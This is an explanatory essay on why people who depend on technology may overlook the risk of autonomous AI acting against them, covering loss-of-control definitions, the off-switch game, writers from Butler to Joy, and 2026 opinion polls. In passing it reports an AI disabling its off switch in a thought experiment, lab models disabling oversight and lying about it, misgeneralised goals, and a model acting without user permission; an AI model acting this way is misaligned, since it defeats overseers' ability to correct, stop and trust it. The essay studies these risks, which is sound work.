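# Why people who depend on technology often fail to foresee that autonomous machines could turn against them

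## What does it mean to fail to foresee a danger from machines?

Since the 1860s, writers have claimed that people who depend on machines tend not to see that those machines could one day act against them. Today the claim is mostly about artificial intelligence (AI), especially autonomous machines, which choose and carry out actions without a person approving each one. Mild versions are already on sale. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, offers assistants called dots. According to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), dots run all the time, flag changes in a user's email and calendar without a prompt, and browse websites on their own cloud computer, though the user still confirms every payment. Dots are AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line.

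By autumn 2026 most Americans told pollsters that they were worried about such machines, so the claim is false if it means that nobody worries about them. Whether it is true in another sense depends on how one defines "depend", "act against" and "foresee".

### Use and dependence

Use is how often a person works with a technology, and dependence is how much a person or a society would lose if the technology went away. Someone can ask a chatbot for recipe ideas every evening yet lose almost nothing if it disappears, while a patient who has never used an AI system may rely heavily on the one that reads hospital scans. Most surveys measure use, which is much easier to ask about.

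Use is now enormous: in December 2026 OpenAI put ChatGPT at more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Mediasat. Among 2,473 American small-business owners who answered a Goldman Sachs survey that August, 86% used AI but only 15% had built it fully into their core operations, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). (They were all alumni of the bank's own training programme, so they may not resemble other small firms.)

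In a 2026 US Chamber of Commerce report, summarised in *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (Texas Border Business, 2026), 75% of small businesses that use AI expected limits on access to hurt their bottom line. This question comes closer to measuring dependence because it concerns what the firm would lose. The Chamber is a business lobby, and limits on access are the sort of thing it lobbies against, so the figure deserves some caution.

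### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse is harm that people do with a machine as their tool, as when a fraudster clones an executive's voice to talk an employee into transferring money. Loss of control is when AI systems act against people's interests and people cannot stop or correct them. The two can overlap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a large consensus review of the research, takes seriously the possibility that a person could deliberately direct an AI system to escape oversight. Misuse and loss of control still require different kinds of foresight, because someone who fears voice-clone fraud has foreseen a danger from other people but may never have considered one from the machine itself.

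Researchers do not agree on how bad things must get before "loss of control" applies. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, compared definitions from AI research, legislation and industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and found no consensus. Some definitions cover only cases where people have no clear way to regain control, while others include cases where they might regain it. The researchers propose three degrees. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult, perhaps very costly, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. A person could reasonably think a deviation almost certain and extinction absurd, but a poll question about "losing control of AI" would record a single answer for both.

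Some definitions of loss of control also include dependence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* counts passively ceding control as a form of losing it, alongside cases where AI systems actively undermine control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) describes one passive route, in which people rely on AI systems for so long that they lose survival skills, control over infrastructure, or the ability to decide together to shut the systems off. This can happen without any machine resisting them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) goes further and emphasizes what humans can no longer do more than what AI systems can do. On these accounts, dependence would be part of the danger as well as a possible reason for overlooking it.

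The older claim, though, is about machines that act. People find this version hardest to believe, partly because "turning against us" seems to require hatred.

### Harm without malice

A machine can turn against its owner without hating them. Suppose a robot's only job is to bring its owner coffee, and its designers wrote that goal as a score of 1 if the cup arrives and 0 if it does not. They left out everything else the owner cares about, including the cat asleep in the hallway, because nobody lists such things when asking for coffee. The robot has an off switch, which it is physically able to disable. Its software estimates a 30% chance that the owner will press the switch during the trip.

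The robot's expected score is 0.7 if it leaves the switch alone, and 1 if it disables the switch first and nothing else can stop it. A machine that always picks the action with the higher expected score will disable the switch, and then drive over the cat if the cat is on the shortest path.

The owner does not appear as an enemy in that calculation. The owner's hand on the switch counts in the same way as a closed kitchen door, as something that makes coffee less likely. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) repeats the computer scientist Stuart Russell's line, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Nobody programmed a wish to survive, but staying switched on is useful for nearly any errand.

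*The Off-Switch Game* treats the problem as a game between a human, who can press the switch, and a robot, which can disable it, and shows what changes the robot's choice. Suppose now that the robot's software treats its goal as a guess about what the owner wants. It assigns a 70% chance that the trip is worth +1 to the owner and a 30% chance that it is worth −2 because of the cat.

- If the robot disables the switch and goes, the expected value is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.1.
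- If it leaves the switch alone, and the owner stops it only in the bad cases, the expected value is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

A robot that is unsure of its goal has a reason to keep its off switch working, because it can learn from a press that it had the goal wrong. This holds only if the owner is not too irrational, since random presses give the robot very little information. In this model, the trouble comes from a machine being certain of a badly specified goal, not from its intelligence alone.

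Real AI systems have no tidy score sheet like this one. Their behaviour comes from training, and developers cannot fully predict it. But researchers have seen the same gap between the goal people intended and the goal the system pursued. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which human feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that they were correct, without making them correct more often. In another experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent went past it to the old spot. In laboratory tests, models given a goal to achieve "at all costs" have also disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about having done so.

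These were laboratory results, and the same review, from February 2026, judged that the AI systems of the time posed no immediate risk of loss of control. Overreach has since become a commercial problem too. According to a Wall Street Journal story that TVN24 relayed in *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*, in September OpenAI dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that continued tasks without asking the user's permission and sometimes used outside tools even when that was risky. Such behavior is far from causing extinction, but the coffee robot example would lead one to expect it even without malice.

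### Four steps at which foresight can fail

A person can miss a danger from machines in four ways. She may never have heard of it. She may have heard of it but think it unlikely. She may think it likely but rank it below her other problems, or she may rank it high and still do nothing.

Concern here means saying that one is worried when asked. Salience means how high that worry ranks among a person's other worries, especially when nobody has prompted it. A pollster who asks "How worried are you about AI?" measures concern and to some extent creates it, because the respondent may not have thought about AI recently.

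The idea of splitting foresight into steps is borrowed from health psychology, where it has some evidence behind it. Weinstein and Sandman (1992), in *A Model of the Precaution Adoption Process*, drew on seven sets of data about homeowners in New Jersey and radon, a natural gas that collects in houses and causes lung cancer. Their model runs from never having heard of a hazard, through having heard of it but never having thought about acting, to deciding, planning and finally acting. (It has no separate stage for ranking one hazard against others, so it does not match the four steps exactly.)

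Homeowners who had never thought about testing their house for radon rated their concern about it at 3.04 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5. Their average was almost the same as that of people who were undecided about testing (3.00), and well above that of people who had considered a test and rejected it (2.22). So people can report moderate concern about a hazard they have never thought about seriously.

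The other striking gap was between planning and acting, as only 24% to 28% of the people who said they planned to test went on to order or carry out a test, depending on the study. None of the beliefs Weinstein and Sandman measured predicted who would follow through. When asked why they had not tested yet, 43% of the planners said they did not know which test was best.

Different factors also seemed to matter at different stages. Knowledge about radon best distinguished people who had thought about testing from those who had not, but it was a poor predictor of what they then decided. That decision was associated with how likely people thought a problem in their own home was and how worried they felt. Weinstein and Sandman acknowledge that most of this evidence is correlational, which limits how much can be concluded from it. Still, it suggests that a single explanation for why people fail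 to foresee a danger may not apply at every stage.

Radon was also an easier case than AI. A homeowner could find out whether their home had a radon problem with a kit that cost between $10 and $50. No such kit exists for loss of control, and "acting" has to mean something vaguer, such as closely restricting what an AI agent can do, voting on the issue, giving money, or perhaps refusing a job.

Imagine a bookkeeper called Joan who keeps the accounts of four restaurants. She has read several news stories about AI agents that ignored their instructions. She would tell a pollster that people will probably lose control of AI at some point, and that this worries her a lot. But if a friend asked what was on her mind, she would talk about the rent, her father's memory and a client who pays late. Her own AI agent prepares the restaurants' payments. She approved each one until June, when she turned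 the approvals off because they took half an hour a day. She has never written to a politician about AI or let it affect her vote.

Joan has heard of the danger and thinks it likely, but she ranks it low and does nothing about it. A survey of concern would count her as worried, though at work she appears never to have heard of the problem. She also depends on the agent more than the half hour it saves her suggests, since she took on the fourth restaurant only because the agent freed up the time.

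### Complacency is a judgement

Complacency is giving a danger less attention than the available evidence warrants. To call Joan complacent, we need to know both how much attention she gives the danger and how much she ought to give it.

People who study automation have run into the same difficulty. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, define complacency as "sub-optimal monitoring" of an automated system, which assumes that an optimum exists. Researchers can calculate that optimum if the setting is narrow enough. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* does this for a flight simulation in which operators handle several tasks, one of them automated. The model calculates how often an operator should look at each task, then assigns a penalty to the way real operators divide their attention. The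 best checking pattern stayed the same however reliable the automation was. With such a benchmark, the judgment that an operator checked too little is close to a measurement.

Part of Joan's conduct could in principle be judged the same way. Someone who knew how often her agent sends a wrong payment, and what a wrong payment costs, could say whether half an hour a day was worth it.

Nobody can do that sum for loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the risk as uncertain in likelihood and potentially extreme in severity, and experts disagree about it. Some find human extinction plausible. Others think AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. An expert from the first camp would probably call Joan complacent, and one from the second would say she has her priorities about right, even if the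 two agreed on every fact about her. Evidence that people pay little attention to the danger therefore cannot show that they are complacent without a separate argument about how large the danger is. Some critics hold that people are right to rank it low.

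## Who first made this claim, and how did they argue it?

Stories about creations that turn on their makers are older than the claim about dependence. In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), a student builds a creature that kills people he loves. But nobody in the novel relies on the creature, and its maker is horrified by it as soon as it opens its eyes. The claim about dependence is about a whole society that depends on its machines and sees little to worry about. In 1863 Samuel Butler, a 27-year-old English sheep farmer in New Zealand, suggested that his own society was like this.

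### Samuel Butler expected kind masters

Butler argued this in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter printed in The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, on 13 June 1863 under the pseudonym Cellarius. Charles Darwin had published *On the Origin of Species* less than four years earlier, and Butler applied its reasoning to clocks and steam engines. He argued that machines survive according to their usefulness to people, and that this selection works much faster than natural selection among animals. People were also giving machines more and more "self-regulating, self-acting power", which Butler thought would do for machines what intellect had done for humans.

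He expected people to end up as the inferior race, but his machines never attack anyone. They treat people as people treat horses and dogs, because they need humans to feed, repair and build them. Butler thought humans would probably be better off that way. (He also claimed that meat-eating had made animals happier on balance, so readers had some warning about the tone.)

Butler's letter ends with a call to destroy every machine. He wrote that if anyone objected that this was impossible, the objection would prove that "our servitude has commenced in good earnest". But being unable to give something up shows dependence, not loss of control. Victorian Britain could not have given up wheat either, though wheat did not control people.

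Butler returned to the subject in his 1872 novel *Erewhon*. A traveller finds a country whose people once destroyed every machine less than 271 years old, after a scholar's book convinced them that machines would supplant humanity. The scholar argues that people elsewhere would not notice this happening, because custom is powerful and each new machine changes life too little to shock anyone's sense of dignity. People's wants would never openly clash with the machines' needs, so there would be no moment at which to resist.

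The scholar also argues that people can be trapped even when they foresee the danger. Those who neglect the best machines fall behind those who use them, and may be ruined. A mill owner could therefore foresee the danger and still buy the new loom, because if he alone refused it, he would go bankrupt without slowing the advance of machines. Of the four steps set out earlier, he fails only at the last one, acting.

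Butler, the first well-known author of the claim, also wrote one of its first rebuttals. In *Erewhon*, a second scholar argues that machines are extra limbs, so that a spade is a longer forearm and a person with better machines is a more capable person. In the preface, Butler traces this view to another article in The Press and says that it led him to the theory in his later book *Life and Habit*.

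### E. M. Forster described it from the inside

In E. M. Forster's 1909 short story *The Machine Stops*, people live underground in identical rooms, where a global Machine supplies air, food, music and conversation. Vashti, who gives lectures through the Machine, is content, but her dissatisfied son, Kuno, climbs out to see the surface.

Butler had asserted that people would get used to their machines, and Forster shows how this might happen. The Machine begins to fail in small ways: the music develops gasping sighs, the artificial fruit goes mouldy, the bath water stinks and the poetry machine produces bad rhymes. People complain about each fault, then stop. Vashti eventually hears the sighs as part of the melody.

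People cannot adapt to going without sleep, so they are furious when the beds stop appearing. But they conclude that "Some one is meddling with the Machine" and call for that person's death. They can imagine misuse by a human enemy more easily than a fault in the system they live by. The committee in charge of repairs calms them by admitting that the repair system needs repair, and a famous lecturer urges everyone to wait patiently for its recovery.

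Forster offers two other reasons why nobody foresees the collapse. First, each person knows a small part of the Machine, and no living person understands all of it. Second, people revere the Machine. They pray to its instruction book, although they avoid the word "religion", and those who refuse a minimum of worship risk expulsion to the surface, which they believe is fatal. When Kuno warns his mother that the Machine is stopping, she laughs. She tells a friend that the idea "would be impious if it was not mad".

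The Machine mostly kills by failing. The air and light give out, and people who have never lived without them die. An important exception comes after Kuno reaches the surface. Long white worms belonging to the repair system drag him back down, and one pierces the throat of a woman who had come to help him, killing her. The worms also carry off the brushwood, the ferns and everything else they can move. Kuno thinks something evil is at work, but this looks more like indiscriminate tidying than hatred, and the coffee robot would have treated the cat in much the same way.

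Forster chose how his characters behaved, so his story isn't evidence that real people would put up with the foul bath water. It is useful because it describes the process in enough detail that someone could look for it.

### Turing thought fear could produce disbelief

Alan Turing, the mathematician who helped found computer science, turned the idea from fiction into a prediction. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme in Manchester, he argued that thinking machines would soon surpass human abilities. He added that they would not die and could improve their thinking by talking to one another. He concluded that "we should have to expect the machines to take control", and referred listeners to *Erewhon*.

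Turing gave very little argument for this prediction. Being cleverer than someone does not automatically give one power over them, and Turing left out the steps in between, such as who would connect the machines to anything important and why. Dependence is one possible explanation, which Butler had already proposed, but Turing did not develop it in the talk.

He also predicted great opposition to building such machines, including from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs. He thought this fear was probably mistaken, because people would have plenty to do trying to keep up with the machines.

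A year earlier, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing had described a different reaction, the "heads in the sand" objection. Some people find the consequences of thinking machines so dreadful that they hope, and so believe, that machines cannot think. He suspected this reaction was strongest among intellectuals, who value thinking highly and like to base their belief in human superiority on it. If he was right, some people dismiss the danger because it frightens them, and their calm is little evidence of how they would feel if they took it seriously. But Turing gave no way to distinguish them from people who dismiss the danger because the argument for it is weak.

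### Anders blamed the imagination

In the first volume of *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* ("The Obsolescence of Human Beings", 1956), the German-Jewish philosopher Günther Anders argued that people's power to make things had outgrown their power to imagine what those things do. He called the difference the Promethean gap, after the Titan who gave humans fire. He was writing mainly about the atomic bomb. A government can plan the deaths of a hundred thousand people, but the planners can picture perhaps ten of the dead and mourn one.

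Anders called the result "apocalypse blindness". A catastrophe can be too big to feel, just as a sound can be too high to hear. He added two social causes. People raised to believe in progress find it hard to imagine an ending, and modern work splits a project into so many tasks that nobody feels responsible for the product. A technician may test valves conscientiously for thirty years without thinking much about what they are for.

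Anders also described what he called Promethean shame, people's embarrassment at seeming less perfect than manufactured products. People who see themselves as more fallible than a machine are unlikely to overrule it, even when it is wrong.

The Promethean gap has a serious weakness as an explanation of inattention. It should apply to anything vast, yet many people feared nuclear war. Thousands joined the first big march to Britain's nuclear weapons centre at Aldermaston in 1958, and Anders himself became a prominent campaigner against the bomb. He could reply that even the marchers felt too little, but then it is hard to say what evidence would count against his theory. Psychologists have since tested narrower ideas about imagination, which are easier to disprove.

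People struggle to imagine the effects of a bomb, but everyone knows what a bomb is for. To foresee losing control of an autonomous machine, they have to imagine a harmful course of action that nobody chose.

### Wiener and Samuel argued about whether machines could surprise us

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the common assumption that a machine can never surpass its makers because they put everything into it. Machines that learn from experience were already surpassing their makers at board games.

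His argument combines two problems, the first of which is speed. Given enough time, people might be able to understand everything a machine does, but the machine may have finished long before then. If a program carries out 1,000 actions a second and its supervisor needs ten seconds to notice a mistake and press stop, the program will have taken 10,000 actions by then, even if the supervisor understands it perfectly.

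The second problem is that people may give the machine the wrong goal. Wiener imagined a machine that plans a war according to the scoring rules of a war game. If the rules leave out what a country cares about, the machine may sacrifice the country's survival to win "a nominal victory on points". He compared this with the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, who orders a broom to fetch water and nearly drowns because he cannot make it stop.

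People can correct a slow machine's bad goal when they see the results, and speed is welcome when the goal is right. But a fast machine can act on a bad goal before anyone can correct it, so people must get the goal right before starting the machine. The coffee robot in the previous section fails in this way.

Wiener therefore thought people fail to foresee trouble partly because they plan to watch the machine and step in when necessary, which is sensible only if the machine is slow. In his 1964 book *God & Golem, Inc.*, he added that some people like to hand dangerous decisions to a machine because they can then avoid the blame. He also mocked the hope that automation would spare people from thinking, writing that the future would not be "a comfortable hammock" (reprinted in The Marginalian, 2019).

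Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer whose checkers program was the most famous learning machine of the day, published a reply in *Science* in September 1960, subtitled "A Refutation". Samuel argued that a machine has no will. Its apparent intentions are either the programmer's own or derived from them by rules the programmer supplied. He granted that a program might change its own rules, or even design a better machine, but only if someone had first told it how. He thought that anyone who believed a machine could develop a will of its own must either believe in magic or hold that the human will is an illusion.

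Samuel was right that nothing in a computer requires magic, and his reply is a useful warning against saying that machines "want" revenge. But Wiener's argument did not depend on machines having a will. The war-game machine is dangerous because it does what its programmers told it to do. Samuel's own program illustrates this. In a 1959 paper he had reported that it could learn, in eight or ten hours of play, to beat the person who wrote it. Every move followed from his instructions, but he could not have listed the moves in advance, or he would have played them himself.

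Wiener therefore had the better argument about danger. His case has become stronger since then, because much of what a trained AI system does doesn't follow from any rule a programmer wrote. Samuel had the better argument about responsibility, because people choose the machine's goals and decide when to switch it on. Wiener would probably not have objected to that, since he addressed his warning to those people.

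The exchange shows that an expert can miss this danger for reasons other than ignorance or laziness. Samuel knew as much about learning machines as anyone. He looked for a will to rebel in them, correctly found none, and concluded there was no problem.

### Winner described sleepwalkers

The American political theorist Langdon Winner reviewed this tradition in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He used "autonomous" mainly to mean that technology as a whole develops without anyone steering it, rather than that machines act without approval. Many people introduce many devices for narrow reasons, and the devices interact in ways nobody planned. Winner called the result technological drift.

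He also described "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their goals to suit the tools they have. For instance, a school buys a machine to mark multiple-choice tests, and after a few years it teaches mainly what those tests can measure. The staff may then sincerely say that the machine does everything they need. Reverse adaptation would make a danger hard to notice because people would be judging the machine by goals they had already adjusted to suit it.

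In *The Whale and the Reactor* (1986), Winner called the general condition "technological somnambulism", or sleepwalking. He thought it came from the common assumption that people can pick up a tool and put it down again. This leads them to ask only whether someone uses the tool well or badly, and not how their lives change around it. Once a town has rebuilt itself for cars, for example, no individual driver can reverse that choice.

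In his 1977 book, Winner suggested an unusual remedy: disconnecting a technology for a while, or declining to repair it when it breaks. He meant this as a direct way to measure people's dependence on it, not as vandalism. Joan, the bookkeeper, could learn how much she depends on her AI agent by switching it off for a week, though this might disrupt her work for her four restaurants.

Winner's account covers passive loss of control well, but it gives less reason to expect that any particular machine will resist correction. A reader could accept all of it and still find Wiener's war-game machine far-fetched.

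### Joy quoted a murderer

In April 2000, *Wired* magazine published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Its best-known passage about dependence is a quotation from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber. His bombs killed three people and injured 23 others between 1978 and 1995, and he got his manifesto published by threatening more bombings.

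Joy had read the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, which did not name the passage's author, Kaczynski, until the next page. Joy called Kaczynski a murderer and considered him criminally insane, but wrote that this did not refute the argument and felt he had to confront it.

The passage considers what happens if people let machines make more and more of their decisions. People accept the machines' decisions because these bring better results than human ones, so power shifts to the machines without anyone deliberately handing it over or the machines seizing it. Eventually the decisions needed to keep society running become too complex for humans to make, and switching the machines off would amount to suicide.

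This argument is close to Butler's and has the same flaw, because it treats "the machines" as a single thing that people can only keep or switch off as a whole. A country cannot do without its whole electricity grid, but engineers take single power stations out of service all the time. Whether people could withdraw from a harmful AI system depends on whether they have kept a substitute, and the passage assumes without argument that they will not have. Its argument is stronger where there are few suppliers or where nobody remembers how to do the work by hand.

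Joy's own worry was wider, and much of it concerned misuse. He feared that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would produce things that copy themselves, and that small groups could use them to cause enormous harm. He thought people weren't alarmed partly because they were used to constant breakthroughs and accepted each new one as routine. He also blamed the excitement of discovery, which he recognized in himself. He wrote that in his years of designing software and microchips, he had never felt that he was building an intelligent machine. He proposed that humanity give up certain lines of research.

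John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who studied how organizations use technology, replied that Joy had left society out of his forecast. They argued that laws, markets and public protest change a technology as it develops, so nobody can predict its effects from its technical power alone. This is a fair objection to any claim that disaster is inevitable, but a weaker reply to the claim about inattention, because people can't pass laws or protest against a problem until somebody notices it.

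### In 2006 the experts split

Anderson and Rainie (2006) put a version of the claim to 742 internet specialists and other interested people in *The Future of the Internet II*, a survey by the Pew Internet & American Life Project and Elon University. Respondents judged seven scenarios for 2020. In one, automated systems remove people from activities such as surveillance and security so completely that technology beyond human control creates dangers and dependencies "that will not be recognized until it is impossible to reverse them".

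Of the respondents, 42% agreed with the scenario, 54% disagreed and 4% gave no answer. Rainie called it "a very split verdict", according to *Internet Visionaries*, an article on internetnews.com. The researchers had invited known experts by email and let them invite colleagues, so the figures apply only to the people who answered.

The written comments collected in Pew Research Center's *Scenario Three* (2006) are more useful than the totals. Many who disagreed with the scenario thought designers would keep control of what they designed. Fred Baker, chairman of the Internet Society's board, wrote that no computer would be completely out of control until it could stop people from unplugging it. Robert Kraut of Carnegie Mellon University pointed out that earlier automation, such as the replacement of telephone operators, had not produced such dangers. Others expected early accidents to prompt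 safeguards. The programmer Seth Finkelstein dismissed the scenario as "the AI bogeyman", which he said was always about 20 years away.

Those who saw a danger tended to write about complexity. Robert Shaw of the International Telecommunication Union thought that people were installing connected systems faster than they were learning how such systems fail. The writer Howard Rheingold said that power grids were already too complex to control predictably at all times. Elle Tracy, a consultant, blamed programmers' pride in their code, which in her experience made testing and other checks secondary. Gwynne Kostin, of the US Department of Homeland Security, recalled a proposal for a data standard for emergency deployments during Hurricane Katrina, when there was no electricity or internet access. She wrote that people kept forgetting non-technical backups even as these became more important.

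The two sides were partly answering different questions. Baker asked whether someone could switch a machine off, whereas Shaw and Rheingold asked whether anyone would understand the system well enough to know when to do so. Leigh Estabrook, a professor at the University of Illinois, came close to giving both answers. She wrote that humans always have control but often choose to give it up, as when an airline agent says that the computer will not allow something.

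The group that disagreed included many engineers and computer scientists, while many sociologists, government workers and network policy makers took the danger seriously. The engineers and computer scientists may have worried less because they understood the machines better, or because they had a stake in building them. The survey cannot show which explanation is right, because it did not compare people with equal knowledge and different stakes.

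The scenario also combined several predictions with a deadline. Simon Woodside, who ran a software company, thought true AI was 50 to 100 years off, so he could reject the scenario for 2020 without ruling out something similar in 2080. Paul Saffo, a forecaster, thought the question was overdramatic but the trend was correct. He feared that machines would one day treat people as pets, which is roughly the idea Butler had started with.

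### Habit, interest, imagination and social pressure

These authors explain inattention in four main ways, and each explanation gives a different picture of who should be least alert.

Habit is the most common explanation. Butler wrote that people get used to machines gradually, Forster's characters stop complaining about foul bath water, Winner described people as sleepwalking through technological change, and Joy said we have grown used to routine breakthroughs. If habit is the main cause, people should become less watchful the longer a machine works well, and newcomers should notice more than veterans. Researchers can test both predictions directly in laboratory studies of operators.

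The self-interest explanation applies to Butler's competitors, Wiener's decision-makers looking for someone else to blame, and Tracy's proud programmers. If it is right, the people with the most to gain should look least closely at the danger, while people who expect to lose should be alert to it. Turing's threatened intellectuals fit this pattern. But self-interest can also stop people from acting on a danger they see clearly, as with the mill owner and his loom.

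Anders attributes this lack of foresight to a failure of imagination, an explanation that also fits Samuel, who imagined the wrong kind of danger. Such a failure should affect even people who have no stake in the machines and hardly use them. More experience with ordinary software might not help, because a person can use a spreadsheet for decades without seeing it pursue a goal.

Social pressure is clearest in Forster, whose characters treat doubt as bad manners and then as heresy. If social pressure is the cause, people should admit to more worry in an anonymous survey than they do in company. Turing's "heads in the sand" objection describes people who disbelieve in a danger because they fear it, so it does not fit neatly under any of these explanations.

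None of these writers measured public opinion. Butler, Anders and Winner reasoned from what they saw around them, Forster invented his characters, and the 2006 survey covered specialists rather than the public. They mostly assumed that people were inattentive, and then offered explanations for it.

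## How worried is the public that AI will act against people?

Every year since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked American adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Its *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) reports that the "more concerned" share rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in the round of June 22–28, 2026. A companion chart, *Young adults' worry over AI continues to climb* (2026), splits the answers by age.

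| More concerned than excited | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 38% | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 52% | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 51% | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 50% | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 52% | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

Almost all of the rise came between the 2022 and 2023 survey rounds, when ChatGPT was new. Overall concern has barely changed since, although AI systems have become far more capable and companies have started selling agents. But between 2023 and 2026, concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 points among people aged 50 to 64.

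As AI became ordinary, concern clearly fell only among people in late middle age. This counts against the idea that people simply get used to their machines, because concern should have fallen more widely if habit were the main influence.

However, the question doesn't mention machines acting against anyone. Someone who expects to lose her job to a chatbot counts toward the 52%, as does someone who is sick of fake videos. In 2026, 71% of Americans told Pew that they expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, up from 64% in 2024, according to TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* (2026). Measuring worry about autonomous machines requires questions that name them or at least name what they might do.

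### Most Americans have heard of the danger

By autumn 2026, few Americans can have missed the danger of AI simply because they had never heard of it. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent* reports that in a Reuters/Ipsos online poll of 1,277 adults that ended on September 20, 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for slower development and more oversight. People tend to exaggerate how closely they follow the news, and they can follow a story about a slowdown without learning why anyone wants it. But the same month's news included a researcher who publicly quit Anthropic, a leading AI company, because he feared that AI might wipe out humanity.

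Films depicted machines turning against people long before news stories discussed the possibility. In an Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News, Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, brought up *The Terminator* when asked about AI. His main worry was that self-driving trucks would take his job.

The story accompanied a poll of 2,140 adults that the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research conducted on September 24–28. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. People can agree that control is important without having thought about it before, so the answer is weak evidence of foresight, but it does suggest that people no longer find the idea of losing control silly.

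### Three in four say they are concerned about human survival

*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll published by Quinnipiac University on September 30, found that 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Only 11% were not concerned at all.

Seventy-three percent of Americans expressed concern about something close to the worst outcome anyone has proposed. The phrase "could potentially" made it fairly easy to express concern, because people can be somewhat concerned about a possibility they think is remote, as many airline passengers are about crashing. The New Jersey homeowners who had never thought about a radon test were moderately concerned too. The wording is a weaker explanation for the 38% who chose "very concerned."

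The survival question doesn't separate misuse from loss of control, since a terrorist with an AI-designed virus would also threaten human survival. Quinnipiac therefore asked people which concerned them more. 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents harming humanity. 2% volunteered that there would be no harm, and 12% gave no opinion.

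The question measures which fear is bigger, not how big either one is, so the result doesn't show that only a third of Americans fear autonomous machines. A woman who rates her worry about misuse at 9 out of 10 and her worry about agents at 8 would count among the 52%, while her neighbour, who rates the two worries at 1 and 2, would count among the 33%.

A YouGov poll for CBS News gives a better idea because it asked about each danger separately. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) reported that most of the 2,051 adults interviewed on September 16–18 worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. An even larger number worried that people would use the models to harm others. The order is the same as in Quinnipiac's poll, but here a majority feared machines acting on their own.

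Worrying about misuse first is also quite sensible. Fraudsters already clone voices, whereas in February the *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no immediate risk of loss of control. The people in Forster's story who assumed that someone was meddling with the Machine also feared misuse first, but by then their foul bath water was a sign that the Machine itself was failing.

### Far fewer think it likely

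In a survey for Politico on September 13–15, Public First, a London research firm, asked 2,064 American adults how great the risk was that AI would destroy humanity. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reported that 17% thought AI would almost certainly do so, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one.

The Blaze added these up and wrote that more than half of Americans believe AI could wipe out humanity. The sum is 63%, but people can believe something could happen without expecting it to. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, put the chance of such an event at more than 10% within the next decade, according to The Straits Times. A respondent who thought the chance was 10% could reasonably call that a significant or moderate risk while still expecting humanity to survive. Only the 17% gave an answer that clearly means "likely".

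Even that 17% may be too high. Some people rush through online polls without reading the questions, which tends to inflate extreme answers, and a few others probably pick the most extreme answer for fun. The question also doesn't distinguish between AI destroying humanity on its own and people using AI to do it. One in six is therefore a high estimate of the share of Americans who expect autonomous machines to destroy humanity. Many more may expect smaller losses of control, such as an agent that does serious damage before anyone stops it, but a question about the end of humanity doesn't measure that.

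Polls differ on whether worry about AI follows political lines. In the Politico poll, the same share of people on the left and the right thought destruction almost certain, and CBS News also found that views of AI did not closely follow partisanship. But YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported that the share concerned about this outcome rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026 among liberals, while it went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in another poll, conducted with The Economist on September 18–21.

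Differences in wording may explain some of this, since a person can think the risks are very serious without thinking extinction is certain. But if YouGov's trend is right, it is hard to explain by the limits of human imagination alone. Liberals and conservatives presumably share those limits, and the same machines entered their lives over the same three years. Something else, perhaps what the people around them were saying, must have made one group worry more while the other's level of worry stayed the same.

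### Other countries: plenty of polls, few about this

All of the figures so far are American, and so is a large part of the research. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI from 2011 to 2025. Of these, 28% were about the United States and fewer than 10% were about Germany, the next most studied country. Only about one in ten compared several countries.

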